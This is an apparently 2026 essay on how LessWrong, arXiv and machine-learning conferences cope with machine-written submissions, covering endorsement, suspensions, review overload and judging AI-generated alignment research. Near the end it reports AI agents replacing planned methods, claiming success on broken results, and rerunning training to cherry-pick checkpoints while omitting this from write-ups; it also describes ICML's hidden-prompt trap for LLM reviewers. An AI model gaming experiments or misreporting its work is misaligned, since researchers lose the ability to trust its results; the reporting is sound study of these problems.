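Cheng and colleagues advise ignoring bad contributions instead of punishing them, which is relevant to LessWrong's switch from downvoting weak first posts to rejecting them. If newcomers to LessWrong react like people who comment on the news, downvoting encouraged weak authors to post more, and the limits on posting now counteract that. But newcomers may react differently, because aspiring alignment researchers have reason to care what researchers think, whereas people who argue about politics under a news story may enjoy a fight.

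Removal seems to affect people differently from downvoting. Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia newcomers were less likely to stay if another editor had undone their work. Unlike a reverted edit, a downvoted comment stays on the page, where its author can defend it. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that authors may take criticism from a site's administrators more seriously than votes from strangers.

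### Explaining a removal

If that is right, a moderator's explanation could achieve what a downvote does not. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied explanations for removals on Reddit in 2019. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) summarises the evidence as showing that people who receive an explanation are less likely to break the rules again. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Patel and Wohn, 2024) cites research in which explanations also led people to see the removal as fairer and to take part in the community again.

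This is encouraging for LessWrong's practice of giving reasons, but perhaps less so for its use of stock reasons. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) reviews research on how moderators word their messages and reports that sending people to general guidelines makes a decision seem less fair, while a transparent explanation increases trust. Moderators also tend to choose whom to write to, and if they choose authors who seem promising, those authors may do better later regardless of the message.

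According to the same review, people who return after an explanation may have accepted the rule or may have learned how to get round it. The difference hardly matters for a ban on insults, as long as the insults stop, but it matters a lot for machine-written research. An author who is told that a post "sounds like a chatbot" can have the chatbot rewrite it in a plainer style and resubmit the same idea within minutes. Rewording is less likely to be enough when the explanation identifies an unsupported step in the argument, but a moderator has to read the post closely to write such an explanation.

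### Tests that alignment forums could run

Nearly all the data in these studies predate ChatGPT. The researchers measured votes, reverts and moderators' decisions, but none checked whether contributions were true. Alignment forums could fill some of these gaps, since they already make the relevant decisions every day.

LessWrong could, for example, send a random half of rejected authors a short personal note on the weakest step in their argument and the other half only the stock reason, then count how many in each group later write something that moderators accept. Suppose 5% of authors succeed after a stock reason and 10% after a personal note. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the test would need about 430 authors in each group. At ten rejected authors a day, enrolling them would take about three months. The moderators who judged the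 later posts should not know which message the author had received, as on r/science. Recording whether the later posts were machine-written would also show whether the notes had improved the authors' thinking or only helped them get machine-written posts past moderators.

Testing the effect on truth would be easier away from the live site. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes how researchers created six subreddits and randomly assigned volunteers to them for four weeks. They paid members to take part in two, moderated two for civility and left two alone. Researchers could set up similar groups for people who read alignment posts and give them arguments with known errors, some written by people and some by models. They could give each post a random starting score to find out whether a few early upvotes make readers less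 likely to notice the error.

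## arXiv and the machine-learning conferences: endorsement, suspension and overloaded review

Alignment researchers with experimental results usually post a paper on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields, and submit it to a machine-learning conference, where reviewers decide whether it is good enough to accept. Submissions to both have surged, as they have on LessWrong, but on a much larger scale.

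arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so the monthly figure took eight years to double. It doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. That month's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers, for volunteer moderators and a staff of around 30.

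### A quick look from a volunteer

arXiv's moderators hold the highest degree in their field, usually a doctorate. They check that a paper is in the right subject category, meets scholarly standards and would interest researchers there. They don't review it as a journal would, and they give authors no feedback. Authors can appeal a rejection, but arXiv may ask them to get the paper into a journal first, and its decision on the appeal is final.

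Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, described its moderation to Singh (2025) as less peer review than "career review". Moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day, and an experienced one could often tell at a glance whether the author knew the field. A paper announcing that Einstein was wrong would fail because its author didn't seem to know why the claim was improbable or who had already dealt with it. arXiv accepted most papers that passed this test.

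As on LessWrong, moderators can no longer judge machine-written papers well at a glance, because they have to follow the argument to find the gap in it. Ginsparg's examples include papers that make a grand claim in the introduction and never return to it.

arXiv's rejection rate was low and stable for years and has climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg attributed the surge mainly to new submitters, and not to established authors "going to the dark side". By July 2026, the number of papers that arXiv held back for closer inspection had risen even faster than the rejection rate, its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). Smaller servers have had it worse. engrXiv (2025), which hosts engineering papers, declined roughly half of its submissions after machine-written papers became coherent enough to survive a casual look.

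### Why good prose stopped helping

Ginsparg suspected that moderators had been treating good prose as a sign of good work without quite noticing. He co-authored the largest test of that idea, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The paper examined about 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

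To find papers written with a model's help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies with those of the originals, and looked for the model's pattern in later abstracts. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first paper in which the pattern was strong enough. They then compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who had not adopted. They left out the core fields of AI because those were growing fast anyway.

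| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in output after adoption, all authors | 36% | 53% | 60% |
| Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia | 43% | 89% | 89% |

Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained less, between 24% (arXiv) and 46% (SSRN), as one would expect if models mostly save people the work of writing in a second language. Names are a crude guide to a person's first language, but the difference is large.

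The estimated gains are probably somewhat too high. Authors count as adopters only once they submit a paper, and they are more likely to do that during a productive spell, whether or not a model helped. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim causation. However, the gains may be larger now, because current models also run the experiments, while those of 2023 and early 2024 could do little beyond writing.

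For the quality of the prose, the researchers used the Flesch Reading Ease formula,

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

with the sign reversed, so that a higher score means more complex writing. Among papers without signs of a model, those with more complex writing were *more* likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with such signs, they were *less* likely to. The pattern held on all three servers, and also when the researchers measured promotional language instead of complexity.

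The formula measures complexity rather than polish. Lengthening the average sentence from 20 to 25 words adds 5 points, while raising the average from 1.7 to 1.9 syllables a word adds 17. A high score therefore mostly means long words, which a good editor might take out. But fluent, technical-sounding prose is roughly what a moderator notices in a quick look, and it had become a warning sign in one group of papers while remaining a mildly good sign in the other.

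Publication is also a rough measure of quality, so the researchers repeated the test using reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and got the same result. Reviewers may have marked papers down because they sounded machine-written, as the admissions officers described earlier did with essays. In that case, some of the reversal would reflect reviewers' tastes rather than weaker research.

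Kusumegi and colleagues predict that editors who can no longer rely on prose will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions. Researchers outside the English-speaking world would then lose much of what they have gained from models. Within about a month of the paper's publication, arXiv made it harder for people without contacts to submit.

### Four new rules in a year

| Date | Rule | Whom it mainly affects |
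|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must first pass peer review | People who survey a field or argue a case |
| 21 January 2026 | An institutional email address is no longer enough for a first submission | Newcomers |
| May 2026 | One year's suspension for unchecked machine-written text | Careless authors |
| 1 October 2026 | Two new submissions a month, and three active at a time | Very productive authors |

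The first rule applies to papers that report no new results, which makes them the easiest for a model to produce. *Attention Authors* (2025) requires proof that a journal or conference has accepted them, and workshop acceptance generally doesn't count. The rule affects alignment research more than most of computer science, because a paper arguing that some future system might deceive its developers can easily count as a position paper. Its author can post it on LessWrong instead or submit it to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which has had a track for position papers since 2024, but either way the paper reaches arXiv months later or not at all.

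### Endorsement

arXiv has long required an endorsement before an author's first paper in a subject. For most people at known universities this was a formality, since arXiv endorsed them automatically on the strength of their email address. Ginsparg lost faith in the address on a hike with his son, who asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it had produced a complete paper with references and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. Asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, it recommended registering with an institutional email. Alumni and hospital staff often have such addresses too.

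Since January, first-time submitters have needed a personal endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may automatically endorse co-authors who have an institutional address and have registered as an author of a paper that a colleague submitted. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was meant mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

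An endorser must have written a certain number of papers in the area, submitted between three months and five years ago. The page of any related paper shows which of its authors qualify, and the newcomer sends one of them a code. The endorser should know the newcomer or look at the newcomer's paper, but doesn't have to read it closely or decide whether it is correct. arXiv asks endorsers to refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. A refusal can be recorded as a negative vote, which arXiv doesn't show the newcomer.

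Endorsement takes arXiv very little effort because strangers do the work. They gain nothing by it, which is also a long-standing problem in peer review, though a larger one there. One astronomer who gets many requests has announced a policy of refusing them all. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor and be endorsed within a day. Newcomers without contacts can write to another endorser if one refuses, but arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of endorsers at once.

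*Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that arXiv's endorsement requirement puts some groups at a disadvantage, and proposes a provisional route in which arXiv staff could review a first paper. The researcher had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". A provisional route would be fairer, but it would take up moderators' time, which endorsement is meant to save.

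Authors also need endorsement only once per subject, so the requirement may stop a stranger from submitting a first paper, but it doesn't limit how many more an endorsed author submits. arXiv received about 26,000 submissions in September 2025 and 55% more a year later, eight months after the rule took effect. Submissions might have grown even faster without the rule, but newcomers can't have been the whole problem.

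### The one-year suspension

Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the suspension in a thread on X, and Tay notes that it did not appear on a formal arXiv page. Authors may still use models to draft, edit and analyse, as The Next Web explains, but face suspension if they fail to check the result.

- **Evidence.** arXiv must have "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked output. Dietterich's examples, which 404 Media quotes, are references to papers that don't exist and remarks left behind by the chatbot, such as an offer to make changes to a summary or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from the experiments.
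- **Detection.** Software picks out suspect papers before they appear, and readers can file a complaint about those that get through.
- **Confirmation and appeal.** A moderator documents the problem and the chair of the section must confirm it, according to Particle News. Authors can appeal.
- **Return.** Dietterich wrote that after the year is up, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Sigurðsson later described something milder, in which arXiv asks for this in some cases and usually lifts the restriction after three such papers.
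- **Co-authors.** arXiv typically holds everyone on the paper responsible, provided that they agreed to be on it. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, it would leave the main penalty to the collaboration, which can find out who posted the paper without clearance.

Dietterich argues that if authors didn't check what the model wrote, readers can't trust anything else in the paper. That seems right as a rule of thumb. arXiv relies on nearly the same evidence as Wikipedia does for quick deletion, and the risk to honest authors is equally low, though arXiv suspends the person instead of deleting a page.

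arXiv regards the suspension as enforcement of existing standards. It is still a severe first penalty compared with the small first fines that Ostrom found in fisheries and irrigation systems. The rule on co-authors makes it more severe, because a senior researcher with eight students now depends on all eight having checked their references. On the other hand, this gives the senior researcher a strong reason to look, and co-authors are much better placed to check a draft than a moderator is.

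### Can arXiv enforce it?

Zhao and colleagues, including Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, and estimated that thousands of such papers would reach arXiv every year. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, asks whether arXiv intends to suspend all of these papers' authors. Each case needs a decision and possibly an appeal. If arXiv pursues only a few cases, the risk of punishment may be too small to change anyone's behaviour.

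If there were 3,000 cases a year and each took two hours, including appeals, they would take 6,000 hours, or more than three people working full time. arXiv could probably find these people if it had to, but they would have less time for other work.

Selective enforcement may work better on ordinary authors than Richardson expects, because they can protect themselves with little effort. If checking the references takes two hours, and an author would give up 200 hours of work to avoid a suspension, a 1% chance of getting caught is enough to make checking worthwhile. Paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers, have less to fear because the suspension falls on their customers. The rule may therefore deter mills least, even though Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes it because she thinks it is aimed mainly at them.

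Authors can also satisfy the rule without improving the research, since a program can look up every reference and delete the chatbot's remarks in seconds. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible tools for quality control. But they take work to test and deploy, and they soon stop being useful as models improve and authors adapt.

### Limiting everyone

By autumn 2026 the trouble came from authors who could already submit to arXiv. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors were sending in many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Gault also reports that arXiv complained about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several papers.

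Moderators had always been able to restrain unusually prolific authors at their discretion. Boboris says this was practical as long as writing a paper took a certain amount of time, and calls the fixed limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what pace is now reasonable.

Avasthi (2026), a scientist who dictated her complaints to Claude and then argued with it over the draft, objects that moderators' free time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Someone running automated experiments can get from a question to a result in days, and even rejected submissions count towards the limit. She grants that arXiv has a hard problem, since submissions to its AI category alone grew more than sixfold in two years.

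Her description is a little too strong, because the limit applies to each submitter and a group of ten can presumably divide its submissions among its members. The limit does restrict people who work alone, including some independent alignment researchers, though few of them finish more than two good papers a month. A better objection is that it ignores an author's record. LessWrong's limits loosen as readers upvote a person's work, whereas arXiv allows an author with 50 sound papers the same two submissions a month as one who has barely avoided suspension. Because the limit is the same for everyone, nobody can accuse moderators of favouritism, and arXiv has no votes on which to base a variable one.

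### Other ways to choose whom to read

In late 2025 SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, paused most submissions about AI models for 90 days. Moderators can apply a subject filter like this in seconds, but it rejects good papers along with bad ones, and on a general server it would shut out nearly all alignment research. SocArXiv also moderates revised versions of papers, partly because authors can use needless revisions to get a paper announced again. Even so, it accepted 355 new papers in the 30 days to mid-February 2026, a pace 37% above the previous year's.

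Programmers have the same problem with contributions to open-source software. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. He reasoned that AI had removed the effort that used to keep most unqualified people from trying to contribute. A project using Vouch keeps a plain text file of people its maintainers have vouched for, and can automatically close proposed changes from anyone else. Maintainers can also block someone by denouncing them, and one project can trust another's list.

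Vouch resembles arXiv's endorsement, but the maintainers who vouch for a newcomer also have to read that person's contributions. They soon have to deal with any careless work themselves, and they benefit directly if the newcomer turns out to be good. An arXiv endorser has no such stake. An established LessWrong member who sponsored a newcomer would have a stake somewhere between the two. Requiring the sponsor to read the newcomer's first few posts would bring that stake closer to a maintainer's.

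With shared lists, good contributors don't have to prove themselves again in every project. But the lists also spread mistakes, since someone denounced after one quarrel can also be listed as denounced in projects whose maintainers know nothing about the quarrel. The files are usually public, so the person can at least find out, whereas arXiv doesn't let people see that they have received a negative vote.

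### Conference review before the flood

arXiv's rules on position papers and suspended authors both send people to peer review, and in machine learning that mostly means the conferences. These were already short of reviewers.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Recent submissions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | about 9,500 in 2020 | about 21,600 in 2025 |
| ICML | about 12,100 in 2025 | about 24,000 in 2026 |
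| ICLR | about 7,200 in 2024 | about 19,500 in 2026 |

At about four reviews per paper, ICLR 2026 needed more than 75,000 reviews within a few weeks. Conferences get many of their reviews by requiring authors to review in return, a quite literal application of Ostrom's second principle. This requirement guarantees a supply of reviewers, but some of them have little experience and do not want to do the work.

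Review was noisy long before this. In 2014, when NeurIPS received under 1,700 papers, its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions without telling reviewers which papers were being judged twice. Both committees accepted the same 22 papers and rejected the same 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%.

Most of the agreement between the two committees was about rejections. Each committee accepted roughly 26% of the papers and rejected about half of those the other accepted. Two committees choosing 26% of the papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 38%, of them. Weeks of expert reading reduced that disagreement to 26%.

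NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer and colleagues describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review process had been rerun. Several years of rapid growth had therefore not made review noticeably more arbitrary. The analysis also suggests that accepting a smaller share of papers would make review more arbitrary, so conferences have reason to be cautious about becoming more selective whenever submissions rise.

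In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the papers seven years after the first experiment. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among the papers NeurIPS had accepted, but they did among the rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. Citations measure attention at least as much as merit, but if the conclusion is right, it is mildly encouraging for anyone dealing with many weak submissions. It is less encouraging for people who submit unusual work, and for a suspended arXiv author who needs a favourable decision to return.

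Both experiments predate ChatGPT. Repeating them today would show whether the larger conferences still achieve 23%. Organisers could also add machine-written papers with known errors to see how many pass review.

### Reviewers who use models

Overloaded reviewers, like overloaded authors, can use language models to do their writing. After researchers complained about strange reviews at ICLR 2026, Pangram ran its detector over all of the reviews. It classified 21% as fully machine-written and found signs of AI use in more than half. Pangram sells the detector and profits from the attention, but the detector's low false-alarm rate in independent tests makes it unlikely that the 21% is far too high. By the same measure, only about 1% of the submitted papers were fully machine-written. If the fully machine-written reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance (1 −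 0.79⁴) of getting at least one.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the review. ICML 2026 instead had two rules, one that let reviewers use a model to help them understand the paper and polish their wording, and another under which they agreed not to use one. To check on the second group, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a very large list, so a person would almost never use both by chance.

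This caught 506 reviewers, who had submitted 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. After people had checked every case, the organisers rejected 497 papers because the reviewer each was required to provide was among those caught.

The organisers penalised reviewers for breaking an agreement and did not claim that the reviews were bad. The evidence was about as strong as arXiv's and much stronger than a detector's score. But the trap caught only people who gave the whole file to a model and pasted in its answer, and it will work less well now that it is widely known. The 1% is therefore not an estimate of how many reviewers used a model, and it doesn't contradict the 21% at ICLR. Innocent co-authors also lost their papers, as they can on arXiv.

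A model can also comment on a review that a person has written. ICLR tested this in a 2025 randomised trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025). Several models looked for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks in each selected review. If their suggestions passed automatic checks, the reviewer received them privately and could ignore them. More than 20,000 reviews got this feedback, and a control group got none.

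Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average and adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Discussions between authors and reviewers were also longer in the group selected for feedback. This last comparison is the most reliable because it includes everyone assigned to receive feedback, whereas the 27% chose to revise and may already have been more conscientious.

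None of these measures shows whether the reviews became more accurate. Longer reviews can be padded, and blinded readers can mistake detail for insight, as voters on the forums seem to. Still, the design keeps a person responsible for the judgement and uses the model to point out where that person has been lazy. A forum could similarly use a model to prompt moderators to specify which step of the argument they mean before they send a rejection.

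### A journal for alignment research

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues are designing their alignment journal to address the shortage of good reviewers. The journal pays reviewers and publishes their names so that they also get credit, whereas academic employers give little credit for expert comments on a forum, however good. In a small field, though, a junior researcher may hesitate to sign a critical review of work by someone who could later employ them.

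The reviewers also write their own abstract for the paper, combining their assessments. A conference decision gives readers only an accept or reject, which the NeurIPS experiments found to be rather unreliable. In an abstract that takes a minute to read, reviewers who have read the paper closely can explain which result is solid and which step they doubt. This would be useful even when they disagree about the paper. The founders also plan to automate some of the process, with tools they expect to keep changing as models improve.

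The journal can't filter all the papers that conferences and workshops receive. At its expected cost of about $3,000 a paper, reviewing the 801 submissions to the 2026 interpretability workshop would have cost $2.4 million, and reviewing ICLR's 19,500 would have cost nearly $60 million. Somebody still has to decide, quickly and cheaply, which papers deserve a full review. The journal began by inviting authors its editors already knew, which solves this problem the same way endorsement does. Once anyone can submit, the editors will have to make a first selection from strangers' work without help from the paid reviewers, who see only the papers the editors send them.

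## Judging machine-written alignment research by its content

A valid proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it, so a rule against machine-written text can keep out true results. In October 2026 OpenAI published its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about the minimum time needed to solve a certain logic puzzle. If an unknown student had posted a result of that importance to LessWrong in a model's own words, the site's software might well have rejected it before anyone looked at the mathematics.

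LessWrong's rule covers wording, however, and people may still use models to do research. Oliver Habryka, the administrator who defended the rule, assumed that models had done a large share of the work behind a recent empirical post by the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and he had no objection. The rule therefore excludes a true result only if nobody rewrites the text. In March 2026, people argued at length about whether it is reasonable to ask for that rewriting.

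### The dispute over automated alignment research

A user told Habryka that the new labels would stigmatise attempts to automate alignment research and push the people making those attempts to publish elsewhere. Authors would have to do good research and also persuade readers to look at it despite the label. The user thought good research should be enough, since the people who are best at getting research out of models may not be the ones LessWrong already trusts. Academics were already reporting that models could help produce whole papers in social science. The user asked why anyone would spend weeks guiding a model through an alignment project if the result would be grouped with careless chatbot essays.

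Habryka replied that the user was ignoring the enormous harm of letting in unmarked machine-written text. He said models could not yet do alignment research to his standard, or at least not so cheaply that the main expense would be an expert's time to check the result and write it up. If that changed, he expected people to have to rethink much more than a forum policy, and he thought it over 80% likely that such work would come from the AI companies first. He also pointed the user to the list of rejected posts.

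The user counted about 12 posts on the list that moderators had rejected by hand for machine writing in six months, compared with 507 posts accepted in February alone. The count is low because it leaves out rejections made by software, which were the vast majority, so it doesn't measure how much the filter was blocking.

Habryka's point about expense depends on the price of automated research, which is falling. If a good piece of automated research costs thousands of dollars, a day of an expert's time adds fairly little. But in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each, and none was good enough for a leading conference. If agents could write good papers at that price, rewriting them would be nearly the whole cost, and the user's complaint would be much stronger. A forum would also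 have to expect far more bad papers if each cost $9 to produce than if each cost $3,000.

The user proposed several alternatives. One was to let authors spend karma to have their machine-written work placed in a separate, more respectable category. Another was to give users with at least 100 karma a credit account for trustworthy use of models, which they would overdraw by repeatedly posting poor work.

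Both ideas make authors bet on their own judgement. Suppose an author thinks a post has a probability *p* of being good, gains the equivalent of *V* karma points if readers agree, and loses a stake of *K* if they don't. Posting is worthwhile when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *K*.

With *V* at 20 and *K* at 10, *p* has to be above one-third. Authors who privately doubt their work would stay away without moderators having to identify them. The stake would be less of a deterrent to someone whose chatbot has been praising their theory for months, since that person's *p* is close to 1, though an overdrawn account would eventually stop them. Somebody would still have to read each post to settle the bet. As with a karma threshold, outsiders would start with nothing to stake.

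The user also suggested having the detector, rather than authors, label posts, and gradually adjusting it to recognise bad work instead of machine-written work. Nobody has built such a detector for alignment research in general, though mathematicians have something close to it for proofs.

### What a proof checker can settle

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now models, write proofs that a computer can check. The author states the theorem and its definitions in Lean, then supplies the proof in steps small enough for the program to test each one against fixed logical rules. The journalist Hartnett explains that mathematicians can break a problem into pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that each piece is right.

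The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof in Lean, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A sceptic could check the Lean proof without trusting OpenAI or its model, or knowing how many earlier attempts had failed. Readers still have to check that the statement in Lean means what the author says it means, since Lean also accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. For a well-known problem, checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof.

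The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that correctness is only one of the things mathematicians want. He describes a sequence in which somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, the author explains it, other mathematicians absorb it, and eventually it enters the textbooks in a better form. These steps used to advance together, but models speed up finding and verifying proofs far more than the rest, so verified proofs can accumulate faster than people can understand them. A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check them, and some of the submitters admit they aren't qualified to do so themselves.

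Polished exposition doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Tao observes that human papers tend to signal their hard parts with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which warns readers to slow down. Models often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly.

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors who couldn't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the mathematician Martin Hairer's compatible practice of checking a model's work adversarially, tracing its sources, rewriting it in his own words, and disclosing AI's role when it materially affects the mathematics. LessWrong asks much the same of authors, though for partly different reasons.

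For a forum, Tao's rule seems a little too strict for proofs but about right for the rest of a submission. Researchers could use a verified theorem about a safety method before anyone had a good explanation of its proof, provided they understood exactly what the theorem assumed.

### Theorems, experiments and arguments

Most alignment research isn't mathematics, and how far a forum can judge it without regard to its author depends on the kind of claim.

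| Claim | Example | What software can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal theorem | An agent that meets certain conditions has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off | Whether the conclusion follows from the definitions | Whether any real system meets the conditions |
| Experiment with code | A method recognises prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards | Whether the code runs and produces the reported numbers | Whether the test measures what the author says, and whether the result would hold for other models |
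| Conceptual argument | A future system would behave well during training and differently afterwards | Whether the cited works exist and support the claims about them | Whether each step holds and what the argument leaves out |

Theorems are the easiest to verify, but their value to alignment lies mostly in their assumptions, which Lean does not check. Experiments are surprisingly easy to automate when success can be measured by a number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which parallel agents searched for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. This is a standard alignment problem, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues reported that the agents did better than humans in a limited comparison. So the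 user had a point about this kind of work, even if Habryka was right about the posts that LessWrong was receiving.

Conceptual arguments are especially hard to judge by their content, and a case from physics shows how errors can pass peer review. *Physics Letters B* published a paper by the physicist Steve Hsu that developed an idea from GPT-5. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, took a while to conclude that it was wrong. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, quotes Oppenheim's worry about papers that pass review because they look technically correct. One commenter there complained that the paper claimed to show one thing but used a criterion for something else. Peer reviewers missed this in a field with precise equations. Arguments about how future AI systems might behave usually lack such equations, so a similar mistake would be at least as easy to miss.

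Many alignment posts also combine a modest experiment with a much larger claim about future systems. A moderator who confirms the experiment's numbers learns almost nothing about the larger claim, but readers may well trust that claim more after the check.

### How good the work is when nobody steers

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, required AI systems to be the main authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that it received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Papers whose authors estimated that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23% of submissions but 15% of acceptances, so their acceptance rate was about 12%, compared with 21% for the rest. The difference is only suggestive, because it rests on those estimates and on roughly seven accepted papers.

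One accepted paper was about AI safety, and *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes how it was produced. Trehan and Chopra tried to take four ideas from proposal to finished paper using six AI agents, mostly running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude writing the code and text. Three attempts failed. When an experiment became difficult, the agents tended to replace the planned method with a simpler one, and they reported success despite obviously broken results. One agent went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below the established level.

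The fourth attempt tested whether inconsistency among a model's answers to a prompt reveals an attempt to bypass its safeguards, and found that the method could fail on more strongly aligned models. The agents did nearly all of the experiments and writing. But people had chosen the four ideas with advice from researchers who wrote earlier papers, noticed broken output that the agents had missed, and toned down the claims. Readers of the paper would rely on that human judgement without being able to see it.

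Peer review is a noisy test of machine-written research, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted. Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked the researchers behind two unpublished conference submissions to let an agent work on their research question and then grade the paper it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs for each question.

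The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, but the original authors rejected their papers with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their usage budget unused.

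The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But their complaints were specific, and AI reviewers had raised many of the same ones while the agents were still working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One grader found the result so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. Moderators might mistake this kind of hedging for careful thought.

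Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to misrepresent results. The agents gave up attractive claims in favour of dull negative ones. Owen and Bye of Epoch AI got a less reassuring result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved none.

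Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest. Fable's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Picking the best of several runs can make a useless method look respectable. If the method's scores vary around its true average with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten independent runs will be about 1.5 points above that average. Both write-ups also presented old ideas as new.

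The two tests may have differed because Owen and Bye's agents had a number to beat, while the other study's agents had to satisfy a reviewer. If so, agents have the most reason to cheat in the experiments that are easiest to check automatically, and a forum should ask for the result of every run.

Developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. Two newer models did better on their task, though both had apparently seen the human method in training, and neither fully matched it. In mathematics, some open-ended AI work can already pass a stricter test. Tao cites the second round of the First Proof project, in which experts refereed four AI systems' answers to ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave a good enough answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per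 problem. The count of seven uses the best of four attempts at each problem, and a moderator who receives a single attempt doesn't know whether it is the best one.

### Letting models sort the queue

Models could help find the good submissions because they read quickly. Tao expects journals to use models to flag papers with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, much as journals already use plagiarism software, but he doesn't think models can replace human referees.

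The safest checks have definite answers. Software can look up every reference, and at Agents4Science it flagged at least one in more than half of the submissions. It can confirm that a Lean file compiles and that the proof has no missing steps. It can rerun code and compare the output with the paper. It can also search for statements that a paper's results aren't real. Nihar Shah, who studies peer review, found many submissions to ICLR 2027 whose text described their results as simulated placeholders. In statistics, She and Wang (2026) have built a tool that extracts theorems from a paper, tries to prove them in Lean and reports the gaps. In several papers with known errors, which their authors had later corrected, the tool found those errors.

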